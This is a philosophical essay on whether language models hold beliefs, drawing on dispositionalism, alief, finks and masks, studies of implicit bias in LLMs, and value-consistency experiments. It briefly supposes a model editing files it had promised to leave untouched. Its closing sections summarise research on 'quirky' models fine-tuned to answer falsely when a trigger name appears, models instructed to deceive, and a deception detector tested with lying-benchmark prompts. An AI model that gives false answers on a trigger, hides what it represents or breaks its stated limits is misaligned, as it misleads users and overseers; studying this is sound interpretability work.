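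Friedman and Duede borrow part of their argument from a 2017 paper on neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. The paper also describes research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had tested them with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that such signals mostly came from other fish, whereas prey produced narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

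For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and system instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. They recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature being tested. Asking Ana's model where the lease is, just after it has listed her folders, is not a severe test of belief, because a model that merely copied words would pass. Checking whether it still opens the Housing folder after she has repeatedly mentioned taxes is a more severe test.

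Friedman and Duede give a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues as one example of good practice. Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils by calling a tool. Both the answers and the choices shifted after a debate, an attempt at persuasion or some reading. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful even to someone who denies that models have beliefs. It doesn't settle whether the dispositions behind the answers and the choices are independent, because a general sensitivity to the preceding text could have shifted both.

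Corona Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report more favorable results for probes. They found that large models' activations are strongly sensitive to truth, and that shifting the activations in the direction a probe had identified reliably changed the models' behavior. This is good evidence that the models use the information. But the researchers had to observe behavior to learn this, so Friedman and Duede could accept the result. The same method might also help with independence. If changing one internal state altered a model's answers, scripts and commands about the lease but not those about other files, we would know that the three had a common source specific to the lease.

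### Weighing dispositions by purpose

Schwitzgebel lets the person attributing the belief judge which dispositions matter and how much. If Ana only wants to find her lease, the model's direct answers may be all she needs. If she is about to let it delete old folders on its own, she should care much more about what it does with its tools, because it could answer her questions correctly and still delete the Housing folder without first moving the lease she had asked it to keep.

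This approach may seem to grant belief too easily. The search box on Ana's computer also returns "Housing" when she types "lease.pdf". If her purpose requires only a correct answer to that query, the search box seems to believe p too.

Schwitzgebel can reply that our purposes settle only the cases the facts leave open. People may reasonably disagree about whether a fetus or a conscious robot is a person, but no purpose would make it reasonable to classify a coffee mug as one. The search box draws no conclusions from p and doesn't rely on it in any other task, so it is closer to the mug. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some conditions for representation, but they think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

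This reply excludes the search box, but it doesn't settle what to say about a model that answers well and acts erratically. Ana could reasonably say that such a model believes* the lease is in Housing, since she only wants to find it. But if she repeats this to a colleague who plans to let the model clear out the folders, he will probably expect it to save the lease before deleting Housing, and its answers to her questions give him little reason to expect that.

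## Implicit bias, alief and absent-mindedness compared with gaps in language models

People can also say one thing and act on another without lying or changing their minds. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class, the Black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when a white student does, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

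Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realizes at once that he has to take another route. The next day he drives toward the bridge anyway and remembers the email when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after. He also talks his wife into collecting the dry cleaning, although his new route goes past the cleaner's.

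Schwitzgebel uses these cases to separate judgment from belief. Judging is consciously taking something to be true at a particular moment, whereas believing is having a standing pattern of dispositions. A judgment usually brings the matching belief with it. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as department chair, he is immediately disposed to take his questions to John and put his forms in John's box. But Juliet's judgment about race and Ben's about the bridge changed only some of the dispositions they should have changed.

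### What Juliet believes

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet believes what she judges. They place belief in the part of our mental life that responds to evidence and argument, and her reactions in class outside it. Zimmerman adds that we don't treat absent-minded people as ignorant, since nobody would try to persuade Ben by argument that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that we do treat Ben as ignorant to some extent, since we might remind him of the email or tease him for thinking the bridge was open. Similarly, we can praise Juliet's grasp of the research but not the depth of her egalitarian convictions. He also worries that the view is too comfortable, because it would let Juliet consider herself free of racist beliefs once she reached the right judgment, without changing how she grades.

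David Hunter holds that some people in Juliet's position believe what they act on. On his view, she could have a racist belief that she disowns, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view, because Juliet's students and colleagues mostly care about how she treats people. But the view leaves out her considered judgment of the evidence and the side she would take in an argument. Both also affect what she does, and anyone who disowns a belief as false has already lost some of the dispositions that go with it.

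Other philosophers, including Brie Gertler, seem to say that such people believe both things. This requires implicit biases to be beliefs, which is disputed. Spaulding (2021) explains in *Beliefs and biases* that critics consider biases too unstable and too insensitive to evidence to be beliefs, while defenders say that they are stable and sensitive enough, and that they guide action, if haphazardly. Schwitzgebel objects that it is confusing to say Juliet believes both until we add in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have added that, he thinks, saying that she believes both adds nothing. A representationalist could answer, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do about Geraldine, that two stored representations explain the division. Schwitzgebel replies that representationalists themselves require a belief to be integrated with the rest of the mind, and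 that neither of Juliet's representations would be fully integrated.

Rowbottom suggests that belief can shift with context. On this view, Juliet would believe in equality during a debate and stop believing in it in front of a class. As in Geraldine's case, this leaves open what Juliet believes while her mind is on something else. It also doesn't easily explain cases where both tendencies show at once, such as when she agrees with the conclusion of a Black student's essay on racial equality but grades the essay too low.

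Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing in racial equality. He argues that excuses for a missing disposition must have limits, so some people must have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief and no excuse for lacking the rest. He compares them to his computer, which is stable except just after a print job. He might tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Similarly, we could tell someone organizing a debate that Juliet believes in racial equality, but we should give a different answer to a Black student thinking of taking her class.

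This is a good argument that in-between cases exist. Juliet is a convincing example because her bias affects so much of what she does, but Ben is a less clear one. Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe the bridge is closed at the moment he reads the email, then slip back into an in-between state. Schwitzgebel also prefers to say that Ben knows all along that it is closed. He relies on Ryle's distinction between capacities and tendencies, since Ben can get the fact right even when he doesn't tend to use it. Most epistemologists would reject this because they think knowing something requires believing it.

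### Alief

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet up. Visitors who step onto it must believe it will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would do so. Some of them still clutch the sides in fear. Gendler says they "alieve" something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

An alief combines a representation, a feeling, and a readiness to move in a certain way, and these tend to trigger each other. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop frightens the visitor, and her muscles prepare to retreat. An alief prompts behavior directly, by association, whereas a belief affects behavior only in combination with desires.

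Gendler considers whether more familiar states could explain these cases. The visitors aren't uncertain, because people who have doubts about a risk feel lucky when it turns out well, and the visitors don't. Nor have they forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do far more than hesitate. Forgetting doesn't explain her own example either. She once arrived at a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him how useful the cash was without her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

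Gendler also discusses experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. In one, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled as cyanide. In a later version, people were still wary when the label read "not sodium cyanide", because the word "cyanide" was enough to cause the reaction. She concludes that having an alief doesn't involve taking anything to be true, even in imagination.

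The alief account explains the conflict without treating the person's belief as partial or divided. The Skywalk visitor has one belief, that the glass is safe, and an alief that conflicts with it. If the same is true of Juliet, she believes in racial equality and has no racist beliefs. Gendler explicitly denies that her examples are cases of in-between believing.

Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler about the Skywalk. The frightened visitor believes that the floor will hold, because her dispositions depart from the pattern in only a few ways, which we can arguably excuse. She doesn't infer that the glass must be thin, whereas Juliet draws conclusions about particular students and applicants. He also doubts that automatic responses are as insensitive to evidence as Gendler suggests. After he starts parking in a new lot, he soon turns the right way out of his office without thinking. Reasoned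 judgments can also be hard to change. He suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it emerged. Alief therefore seems to explain fear on a glass floor and the search for the wallet well, but Juliet's case less well, because her automatic reactions include judgments about how clever people are.

### Simply forgetting

Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, compares approaches that always give a definite answer about what someone believes with Schwitzgebel's, which sometimes doesn't. Her main argument concerns Frances, who knows that her friend Harry's birthday is April 13 and that he cares a great deal about it. Frances has been overwhelmed with work, and she doesn't call or send a card that day.

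If we say that Frances doesn't believe Harry's birthday is April 13, we make her too much like someone who thinks it is in August, or like a new colleague of Harry's who has never wondered about it. A cake in a bakery window could remind Frances of the date, but the colleague couldn't learn it that way. If we say that she does believe it, Tumulty argues, we need some further mental state to explain why the belief had no effect. If that state is the thought that today isn't Harry's birthday, she has a false belief and hasn't simply forgotten. If it is the thought that Harry doesn't matter much, she had a motive for forgetting, but people sometimes forget things without any motive. Someone who accepts in-between cases can say that Frances wasn't quite acting as a believer would, without adding a further mental state.

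The argument is weaker against a philosopher who thinks Frances has the belief and blames her lapse on stress. Stress isn't a thought about Harry, and it could excuse her just as drink excuses a man who knows French but fails to speak it. The excuse is less convincing if the lapse lasts for weeks, as Ben's might.

Tumulty also points out that we describe people to influence them as well as to report on them. If I tell a friend digging through her bag for a cigarette that she really wants to quit, I may help make it true. Schwitzgebel similarly sees a professed belief as partly a commitment. Someone who says that her students deserve respect has committed herself to working at treating them that way. On this view, one way to tell whether professed values are more than words is to see whether they change what the speaker does afterward.

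### What an implicit test can show

Many psychologists have used the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to find out whether real people resemble the imaginary Juliet. In one version, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. For part of the test, Black faces share a key with bad words and white faces with good words, and later the pairings are reversed. Someone who is faster with the first arrangement counts as having an implicit preference for white people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), in a review of more than 700,000 participants, over 70 percent of the white participants more easily associated Black faces with negative words and white faces with positive ones.

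Psychologists disagree about how well such scores predict behavior. Several large reviews cited in the encyclopedia found average correlations between about 0.14 and 0.37. Squaring these figures shows that the scores account for about 2 to 14 percent of the variation in behavior. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four implicit tests and found that a version of the IAT about a single group, such as Black people, predicted more than the standard version, which compares two groups. However, it predicted people's own reports, such as which policies they supported, and not their observed behavior. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) concludes that implicit tests add almost nothing to simply asking people.

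Defenders reply that low correlations are normal in social science. The correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades, for example, is about 0.24. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports that two IATs, one about race and one about hair, slightly improved on predictions made from self-reports alone. However, *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* compared six implicit measures and found all of them too imprecise to infer an individual's bias.

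None of this undermines Schwitzgebel's argument, because he describes Juliet by how she treats people over years and doubts that an IAT score alone would justify calling anyone racist in the way she is. It is still a reason not to read too much into a single indirect test of a person or a language model.

### Models that pass the explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the IAT for language models. They first gave GPT-4 existing tests of prejudice, and it did very well. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to say which of two people had done something, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

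They then gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels after each. A model might have to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for words such as "wedding" and "office". The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and "boy" to five of the seven sciences, which makes the score

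5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models and 33,600 prompts. Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that the version published in *PNAS* in 2025 found consistent bias on 15.

In a second test, the models had to make decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a white and a Black job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. The models refused about 20 percent of such requests. When they decided, their choices tended to disadvantage the marginalized group, though the bias was weaker than in their word associations.

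Later studies found a similar pattern. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports very little explicit stereotyping but significant implicit stereotyping in every model tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In a study of medical decisions, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, about 66 percent of the models' valid choices followed a discriminatory pattern, compared with the 50 percent expected from unbiased choices. Given profiles of a white patient called John and a Black patient called Marcus, with no evidence about how either behaved, ChatGPT-4o picked John as the one who would follow medical advice.

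These models look rather like Juliet, but there are two important differences. The IAT measures how fast people give answers that the experimenter has already fixed, whereas a model has to choose its answers itself, without a rule to follow. A person with plenty of time might also write "Ben" next to "office" if she thought the task was to guess which words usually go together. That would show that she knows the stereotype, but not that she believes it.

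The other difference is that Juliet's bias affects how she treats individuals one at a time. Bai and colleagues had the models compare two people because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal implicit bias better. On an existing test of 70 yes-or-no decisions, GPT-4 treated different groups almost alike. So its egalitarian dispositions seem broader than Juliet's, and its biased ones narrower. Still, the decisions about jobs and patients are stronger evidence than the word lists that GPT-4 lacks part of the egalitarian pattern, because people could act on those decisions.

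### Stated values and actual choices

Other researchers have looked for gaps in models' values more generally. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, borrow a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To find the stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. To find the revealed ones, they had it choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation,

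ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a ρ near 0 means that they are unrelated.

The size of the gap depended heavily on how Mahajan and colleagues asked the questions. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in every comparison, ρ was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, and those answers were left out of the ranking, ρ rose to about 0.7. Models took these options in at least 48 percent of the abstract comparisons, and some took them every time. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, ρ fell to around zero or below for many, because so few definite choices were left to rank.

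Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from forcing the models to rank values that they otherwise declined to rank. Someone who says that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the case, and then decides case by case, isn't acting against anything she professes. A high correlation can also hide a serious conflict. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first when asked, but last in its choices, and the other 15 values keep their order and each move up one place. Then Σ*d*² = 15² + 15 × 1² = 240, and

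ρ = 1 − (6 × 240)/(16 × 255) ≈ 0.65.

A user who cared about honesty would learn nothing from that figure about the one value that mattered to her.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This is a simple test of whether professed values guide choices, and on the whole they didn't. A few models became slightly more consistent, but many became less so, including all those in the Claude family. An earlier study by Andy Liu and colleagues found that such instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent for a set of three values, but by only 4 percent for a set of six.

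This looks a little like absent-mindedness, but Ben doesn't have the email in front of him as he drives, whereas the ranking was in the model's context the whole time. Gendler's case is closer, since she was searching for her wallet while saying she didn't have it. A model could also fail to follow its list without having lost track of anything, because a list of 16 abstract values doesn't settle what to do when several of them support each option. A simple rule that clearly applied would be a better test. If a model wrote that it must not change any files in a certain folder, changed one ten steps later, and admitted the mistake when reminded, it would be much more like Ben.

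Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first answer to Schwitzgebel's question about manganese was a small slip of this kind. The model could state the atomic numbers it needed but didn't use them until it had written them down, just as Ben corrects himself only when he sees the bridge.

### Reasoning before answering

Juliet can set a considered judgment against her first reaction. The closest parallel in a language model is the difference between reasoning in writing before answering and answering at once. Apsel and Jones tested whether this difference affects bias. They ran the word-association test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes on four pairs of models or settings. For Claude and Gemini, they switched the reasoning setting on and off. For OpenAI, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, a separate model that always reasons. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

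| Model | Average bias, answering at once | Average bias, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the most informative, because the same model gave both sets of answers and its bias fell by more than two thirds with reasoning. We might expect the same of Juliet if she had time to check herself. But reasoning didn't significantly change the bias of Gemini or Llama, so it doesn't reduce bias in every model.

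A second experiment used words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is neutral in meaning, but people mostly use it with bad things like damage and illness, while "restore" tends to go with good things like health. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) connects the associations people show on implicit tests to such patterns in everyday language. The models showed these associations too, and reasoning didn't significantly change them in any of the four. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers have trained into a model. Developers train models to avoid racism and sexism, but presumably not to treat "cause" as a positive word. Apsel and Jones didn't examine what the models wrote while reasoning, so it remains unclear whether a model comes up with a stereotyped answer and rejects it or never comes up with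 one.

We can also ask a model to review its answer. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT gave stereotyped answers in a word-association task. When asked whether it could be wrong, it immediately pointed out the bias. Juliet might disown a reaction in the same way. But the question invites criticism, and a model disposed to find fault whenever asked might also find fault with good answers.

The comparison with people fails in other ways. Gendler describes alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject, usually with a feeling attached, so a model without experience strictly couldn't have one. Schwitzgebel gives another example, a Stoic called Kaipeng who sincerely judges that death isn't bad but trembles on the battlefield. Nothing in these experiments corresponds to the trembling, and if a judgment has to be conscious, a model without experience doesn't make judgments either. Models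 do seem to share people's tendency to pick up associations from the language around them.

A model's fair answers also don't always depend on slow thinking. GPT-4 passed the explicit tests of prejudice without reasoning first, so its immediate answers were fair when the question was openly about prejudice and biased when it wasn't. People may be more similar to models in this respect than they seem. Juliet can say at once that the races are equally intelligent, and Schwitzgebel thinks that many of our judgments are as automatic as our habits.

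This makes it hard to apply Gendler's and Zimmerman's view of Juliet to a model. They locate belief in the responses that follow from reasoning, but for Gemini and Llama those responses were about as biased as the immediate ones. On the in-between view, we don't have to choose one set of responses as the model's belief. Its dispositions only have to split in a fairly stable way, and we can then describe where they split. A company that uses Claude Opus 4.1 to sort job applications with reasoning switched off has less reason to call it egalitarian than a company that leaves reasoning on, and either company would do better to test it on applications than on lists of words.

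## Whether a prompt hides a belief or removes it

Suppose a user tells a language model to play a man who believes that the Earth is flat, and then asks it what shape the Earth is. The model says "flat", although it would have said "round" a minute earlier. The instruction may have hidden the model's belief, or it may have removed the belief for as long as the conversation lasts. The simple conditional analysis can't distinguish these cases because it covers only what the model would say if asked, a weakness philosophers discovered through examples about wires and glasses.

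### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the analysis in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so it is live according to the analysis, but it is dead until a conductor approaches. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches. The wire is then dead according to the analysis, even while it is still live.

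A fink is any condition that adds or removes a disposition at the moment someone would test it. David Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker is much like Martin's device in reverse. The breaker leaves a wire dangerous until someone touches it, then cuts the current before the shock can kill.

A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place. Mark Johnston discussed such cases in 1992. The standard example is a glass wrapped in thick packing, which is still as fragile as it was before it was packed. Alexander Bird made the same point about antidotes in 1998. A poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, even if someone who also took the antidote would survive.

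A mimic produces the response in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis, crediting Daniel Nolan, describes a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. A dish within his hearing would end up broken if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

### Lewis's repaired analysis

A fink works by changing the thing that has the disposition. Lewis therefore added a condition about what the thing is like in itself, and he built up his analysis in stages:

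- A disposition has a causal basis, a property B that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass, B is presumably part of its molecular structure.
- B must be intrinsic, which means that it concerns the thing itself and not its surroundings. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother.
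- We ask what would happen if the thing kept B for long enough after the stimulus arrived, even if it would in fact lose B.
- B has to include everything in the thing itself that helps to cause the response. Otherwise a glass with only half of what makes glass fragile would count as fragile whenever a blow would supply the other half.

Slightly reworded, the result is:

*x* is disposed at time *t* to respond to *s* with *r* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time *t*′, if *s* happened to *x* at *t* and *x* kept B until *t*′, then *s* and B would together cause *r*, and nothing else in *x* would contribute.

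This gives the right answer about finks. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will make a glass he likes unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass would break if it were struck and kept its present structure, so it is fragile now.

Masks are harder for Lewis, because a packed glass keeps its structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. He suggests that this may only be a matter of "book-keeping", since we can say either that a poison is disposed to kill if swallowed and antidotes mask this, or that it is disposed to kill if swallowed without an antidote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension with his requirement that dispositions be intrinsic. If a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, but an identical glass on the shelf is, then the disposition depends on the glass's surroundings. Lewis deals with mimics by suggesting that a fragile thing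 must break through a direct and standard process, and the Hater's intervention isn't one. He doesn't require this of every disposition. HIV is a lethal virus even though other infections cause the deaths.

### Applying the distinctions to prompts

The instruction to play a flat-earther seems to mask whatever led the model to say "round", making it say something else without removing the original disposition. The user might then ask the model, still in character, for a program that computes the distance from London to Sydney. If the program uses the Earth's radius, the model is still relying on the Earth being round.

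A prompt that supplies the answer may be a mimic, making the model seem to have a belief it lacks. If a user writes that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou and then asks what the capital is, a model could answer correctly by copying the name. A model that only copies will fail to draw consequences, such as that someone flying to Ouagadougou is going to Burkina Faso, so if the model does draw them, the prompt has taught it something.

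A fink changes what the model will infer as well as what it will say. Suppose a user sends a long, confident argument that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and ends the message by asking whether this is true. If the argument works, the model will agree, and it may also recommend sheltering under a tree that lightning has already struck. Martin's original device, which makes a dead wire live, has a counterpart in models that reason before they answer. When someone asks whether 112 is divisible by 3, a model may add the digits and write that it isn't. It can then use this fact in the rest of the conversation, but the model may not have believed this before it was asked.

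These classifications depend on what we take *x* to be in Lewis's analysis, because a model's weights don't change during use. If *x* is the model, meaning its weights, no prompt can alter anything intrinsic to *x*. The argument about lightning leaves in place whatever made the model say that lightning can strike twice, so it is only a mask, like the instruction to play a flat-earther. If *x* is an instance, meaning the weights plus the text of one conversation, the argument becomes part of *x* and may remove its disposition. Both descriptions can be true at once, just as a well-packed parcel isn't fragile although the glass inside it is. Which one applies to the belief depends on whether the believer is the model or the instance.

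Philosophers disagree about whether a fink or a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition. Sungho Choi says it can't, so on his view a glass with a built-in property that would strengthen it at the first blow isn't fragile. If he is right, an instance whose system prompt tells it to deny a product's defects has no disposition to admit them, so the prompt isn't hiding one. But this seems too strict for belief, since Stingy Joe's stinginess is part of him and yet only hides his belief about the beer.

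### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, gave up on matching each disposition with one conditional. They imagined a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel, which would break if it landed on a certain corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. The block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass is fragile even if it would survive one very particular fall. They also noted that one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a conditional is simply true or false. Their proposal is:

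*x* is disposed to *M* when *C* if and only if *x* would *M* in a suitable proportion of the cases in which *C* occurs.

Each case is a specific way for *C* to happen, such as a fall from one meter onto a surface of a certain hardness. Finks, masks and mimics then need no special treatment as long as they affect few enough of the cases. The suitable proportion can be less than half. Manley and Wasserman say that someone who would become violent on about a third of evenings is disposed to become violent in the evening.

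This approach works well for language models in one respect. If a strange string of characters makes a model say that the Earth is flat, the string may be an Achilles' heel, and the model may still believe that the Earth is round. Similarly, one correct answer after much coaxing doesn't establish that the model has that belief.

Random sampling makes it harder to measure a disposition by the proportion of cases in which a thing would display it. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes an object that has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. Strictly speaking, there is no kind of fall in which it *would* break, so the proportion is zero, but the object is obviously fragile. The same problem arises for a model that gives a particular answer with probability 0.99 after every prompt. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, uses the word "minkish" for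 dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them. Vetter solves the problem by defining cases so finely that each includes the chance outcome. For a model, a case would be a prompt together with one random draw, and the model would give the answer in 99 percent of cases.

Vetter also asks what a "suitable" proportion is suitable for. A typical fragile glass might break in 70 percent of the cases in which someone drops it, but in fewer than 1 percent of all the situations it could be in, since in most of them it sits safely in a cupboard. Similarly, hardly any of the conversations a model could have are about lightning. To ask what it believes about lightning, we have to pick out the conversations in which lightning matters and decide how often the model must answer correctly.

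### Ninety prompts out of a hundred

Let p be the proposition that lightning can strike the same place twice. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 prompts, and it asserts p in 90 of its answers. Sixty of the prompts are plain questions about p, each worded differently, and the model asserts p every time. Another 30 are questions to which p is relevant, such as whether a tree that lightning has already struck is a safe shelter, and the model asserts p in 27 of its answers. In the remaining 10 prompts, the user insists that lightning never strikes twice, and the model asserts p only 3 times.

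Other researchers could reasonably have chosen different prompts. If the model behaves in the same way within each group, they would get different totals:

| Choice of prompts | Share in which the model asserts p |
|---|---|
| The original 100 | 90% |
| The three groups, weighted equally | 73% |
| Only prompts from insistent users | 30% |
| The original 100 plus 900 more plain questions | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, but if we require 80 percent for belief, it believes p on the first and last choices and not on the other two.

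As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Manley and Wasserman also face a version of Rowbottom's problem about proportions of an endless list, because there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass. A language model avoids this version because it can process only texts up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. We could in principle count all of them equally, but almost all of them are gibberish, so the result would tell us nothing about what the model believes.

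A more sensible choice is to weight prompts by how often people send them, which helps predict what users will see. But a model could then lose a belief overnight because a website for lightning skeptics had linked to it, even though its weights and its answer to every prompt had stayed the same. This would treat a change in the model's users as a change in the model. A developer who needs a single figure can choose a weighting for her purpose and state it. For most other purposes, it is better to report the three groups separately, since this shows that the problem arises with insistent users.

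### Quirky models

Since 2022, researchers have deliberately made language models answer falsely to see whether the correct answers are still represented inside the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of a probe of its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, the first digit of a sum is one too high. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still picked out the correct answers on Bob's.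 The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when Bob's questions were also harder than those used in training. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to answer incorrectly. On simple statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 97 to 10 percent, but Mistral 7B's fell only from 96 to 92 percent.

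The results from the quirky models are good evidence that information about the correct answer survives when "Bob" appears. This information could be the causal basis that Lewis's analysis requires, with the name acting as a mask. But Mallen and colleagues found it mainly in the middle layers. In later layers, the probes' outputs sometimes matched Bob's false answers instead. For a dispositionalist, it also matters whether the information guides anything the model does while "Bob" is in the prompt. Several of the datasets raise a further doubt because they ask, for instance, whether Bob *thinks* that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. A false answer may then correctly report Bob's opinion and not conflict with anything the model believes.

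Long and colleagues also suggest that the factual content survives and that later stages of computation change the answer, but their evidence is weaker. They trained probes to predict the model's own answer, "true" or "false". If a model reliably gives the opposite of the correct answer, any probe that predicts its answers will also separate true statements from false ones. We therefore can't tell from the probe's success which of the two it has detected.

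### Evidence that a belief is masked

One could defend any attribution of belief by positing enough masks, or enough of Schwitzgebel's excuses. If we excuse the ten prompts after which the model failed to assert p, it asserts p in all 90 remaining cases. But a model that asserted p once and denied it 99 times would also assert p in every remaining case if we excused its 99 denials. Someone who thought that the first model believed not-p could likewise excuse its 90 assertions of p. Critics of conditional analyses have a similar worry about the phrase "all else being equal". If the phrase allows too many exceptions, the claim that a glass would break when struck, all else being equal, becomes trivial, because any case in which the glass didn't break can be counted as an exception.

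To count an answer as masked, we need evidence other than the answer itself. As with an excuse, we can remove the suspected mask and see whether the answer changes, as long as this gives the model no new reason to assert p. In the lightning example, the insistent user could write, "Never mind what I think. Please help my daughter with her homework on lightning." Suppose the model returns to p in six of the seven conversations in which it had not asserted it. It was probably humoring the user in those six, and without them it asserts p in 90 of 94 cases, or about 96 percent. If it never returns to p, the user may have changed what the instance believes. The researcher should also send the same request after the model has asserted p, to check that the request doesn't itself change the answer.

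Starting a new conversation would not be a good test of this. The weights are the same, so the model will usually return to its original answer even if the user had completely convinced the earlier instance.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried a test of this sort on Google's Gemini. They gave it role-play prompts from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It almost always dropped the character and said it was Gemini. But when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. They conclude that this prompt seems to change the model's belief about its identity. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just following its instructions, because telling it to *pretend*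 to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

The role-play prompts therefore seem to hide a belief rather than remove it. The conclusion about Qwen is less certain. Permission to stop role-playing clearly cancels an instruction to pretend, but it may not cancel a statement about who the model is, so an obedient model might keep saying it was Qwen without believing it. Smith and colleagues also report that convincing evidence could make Gemini give up the claim. We would expect this of a belief, but a model might also abandon an instruction that became too implausible to follow.

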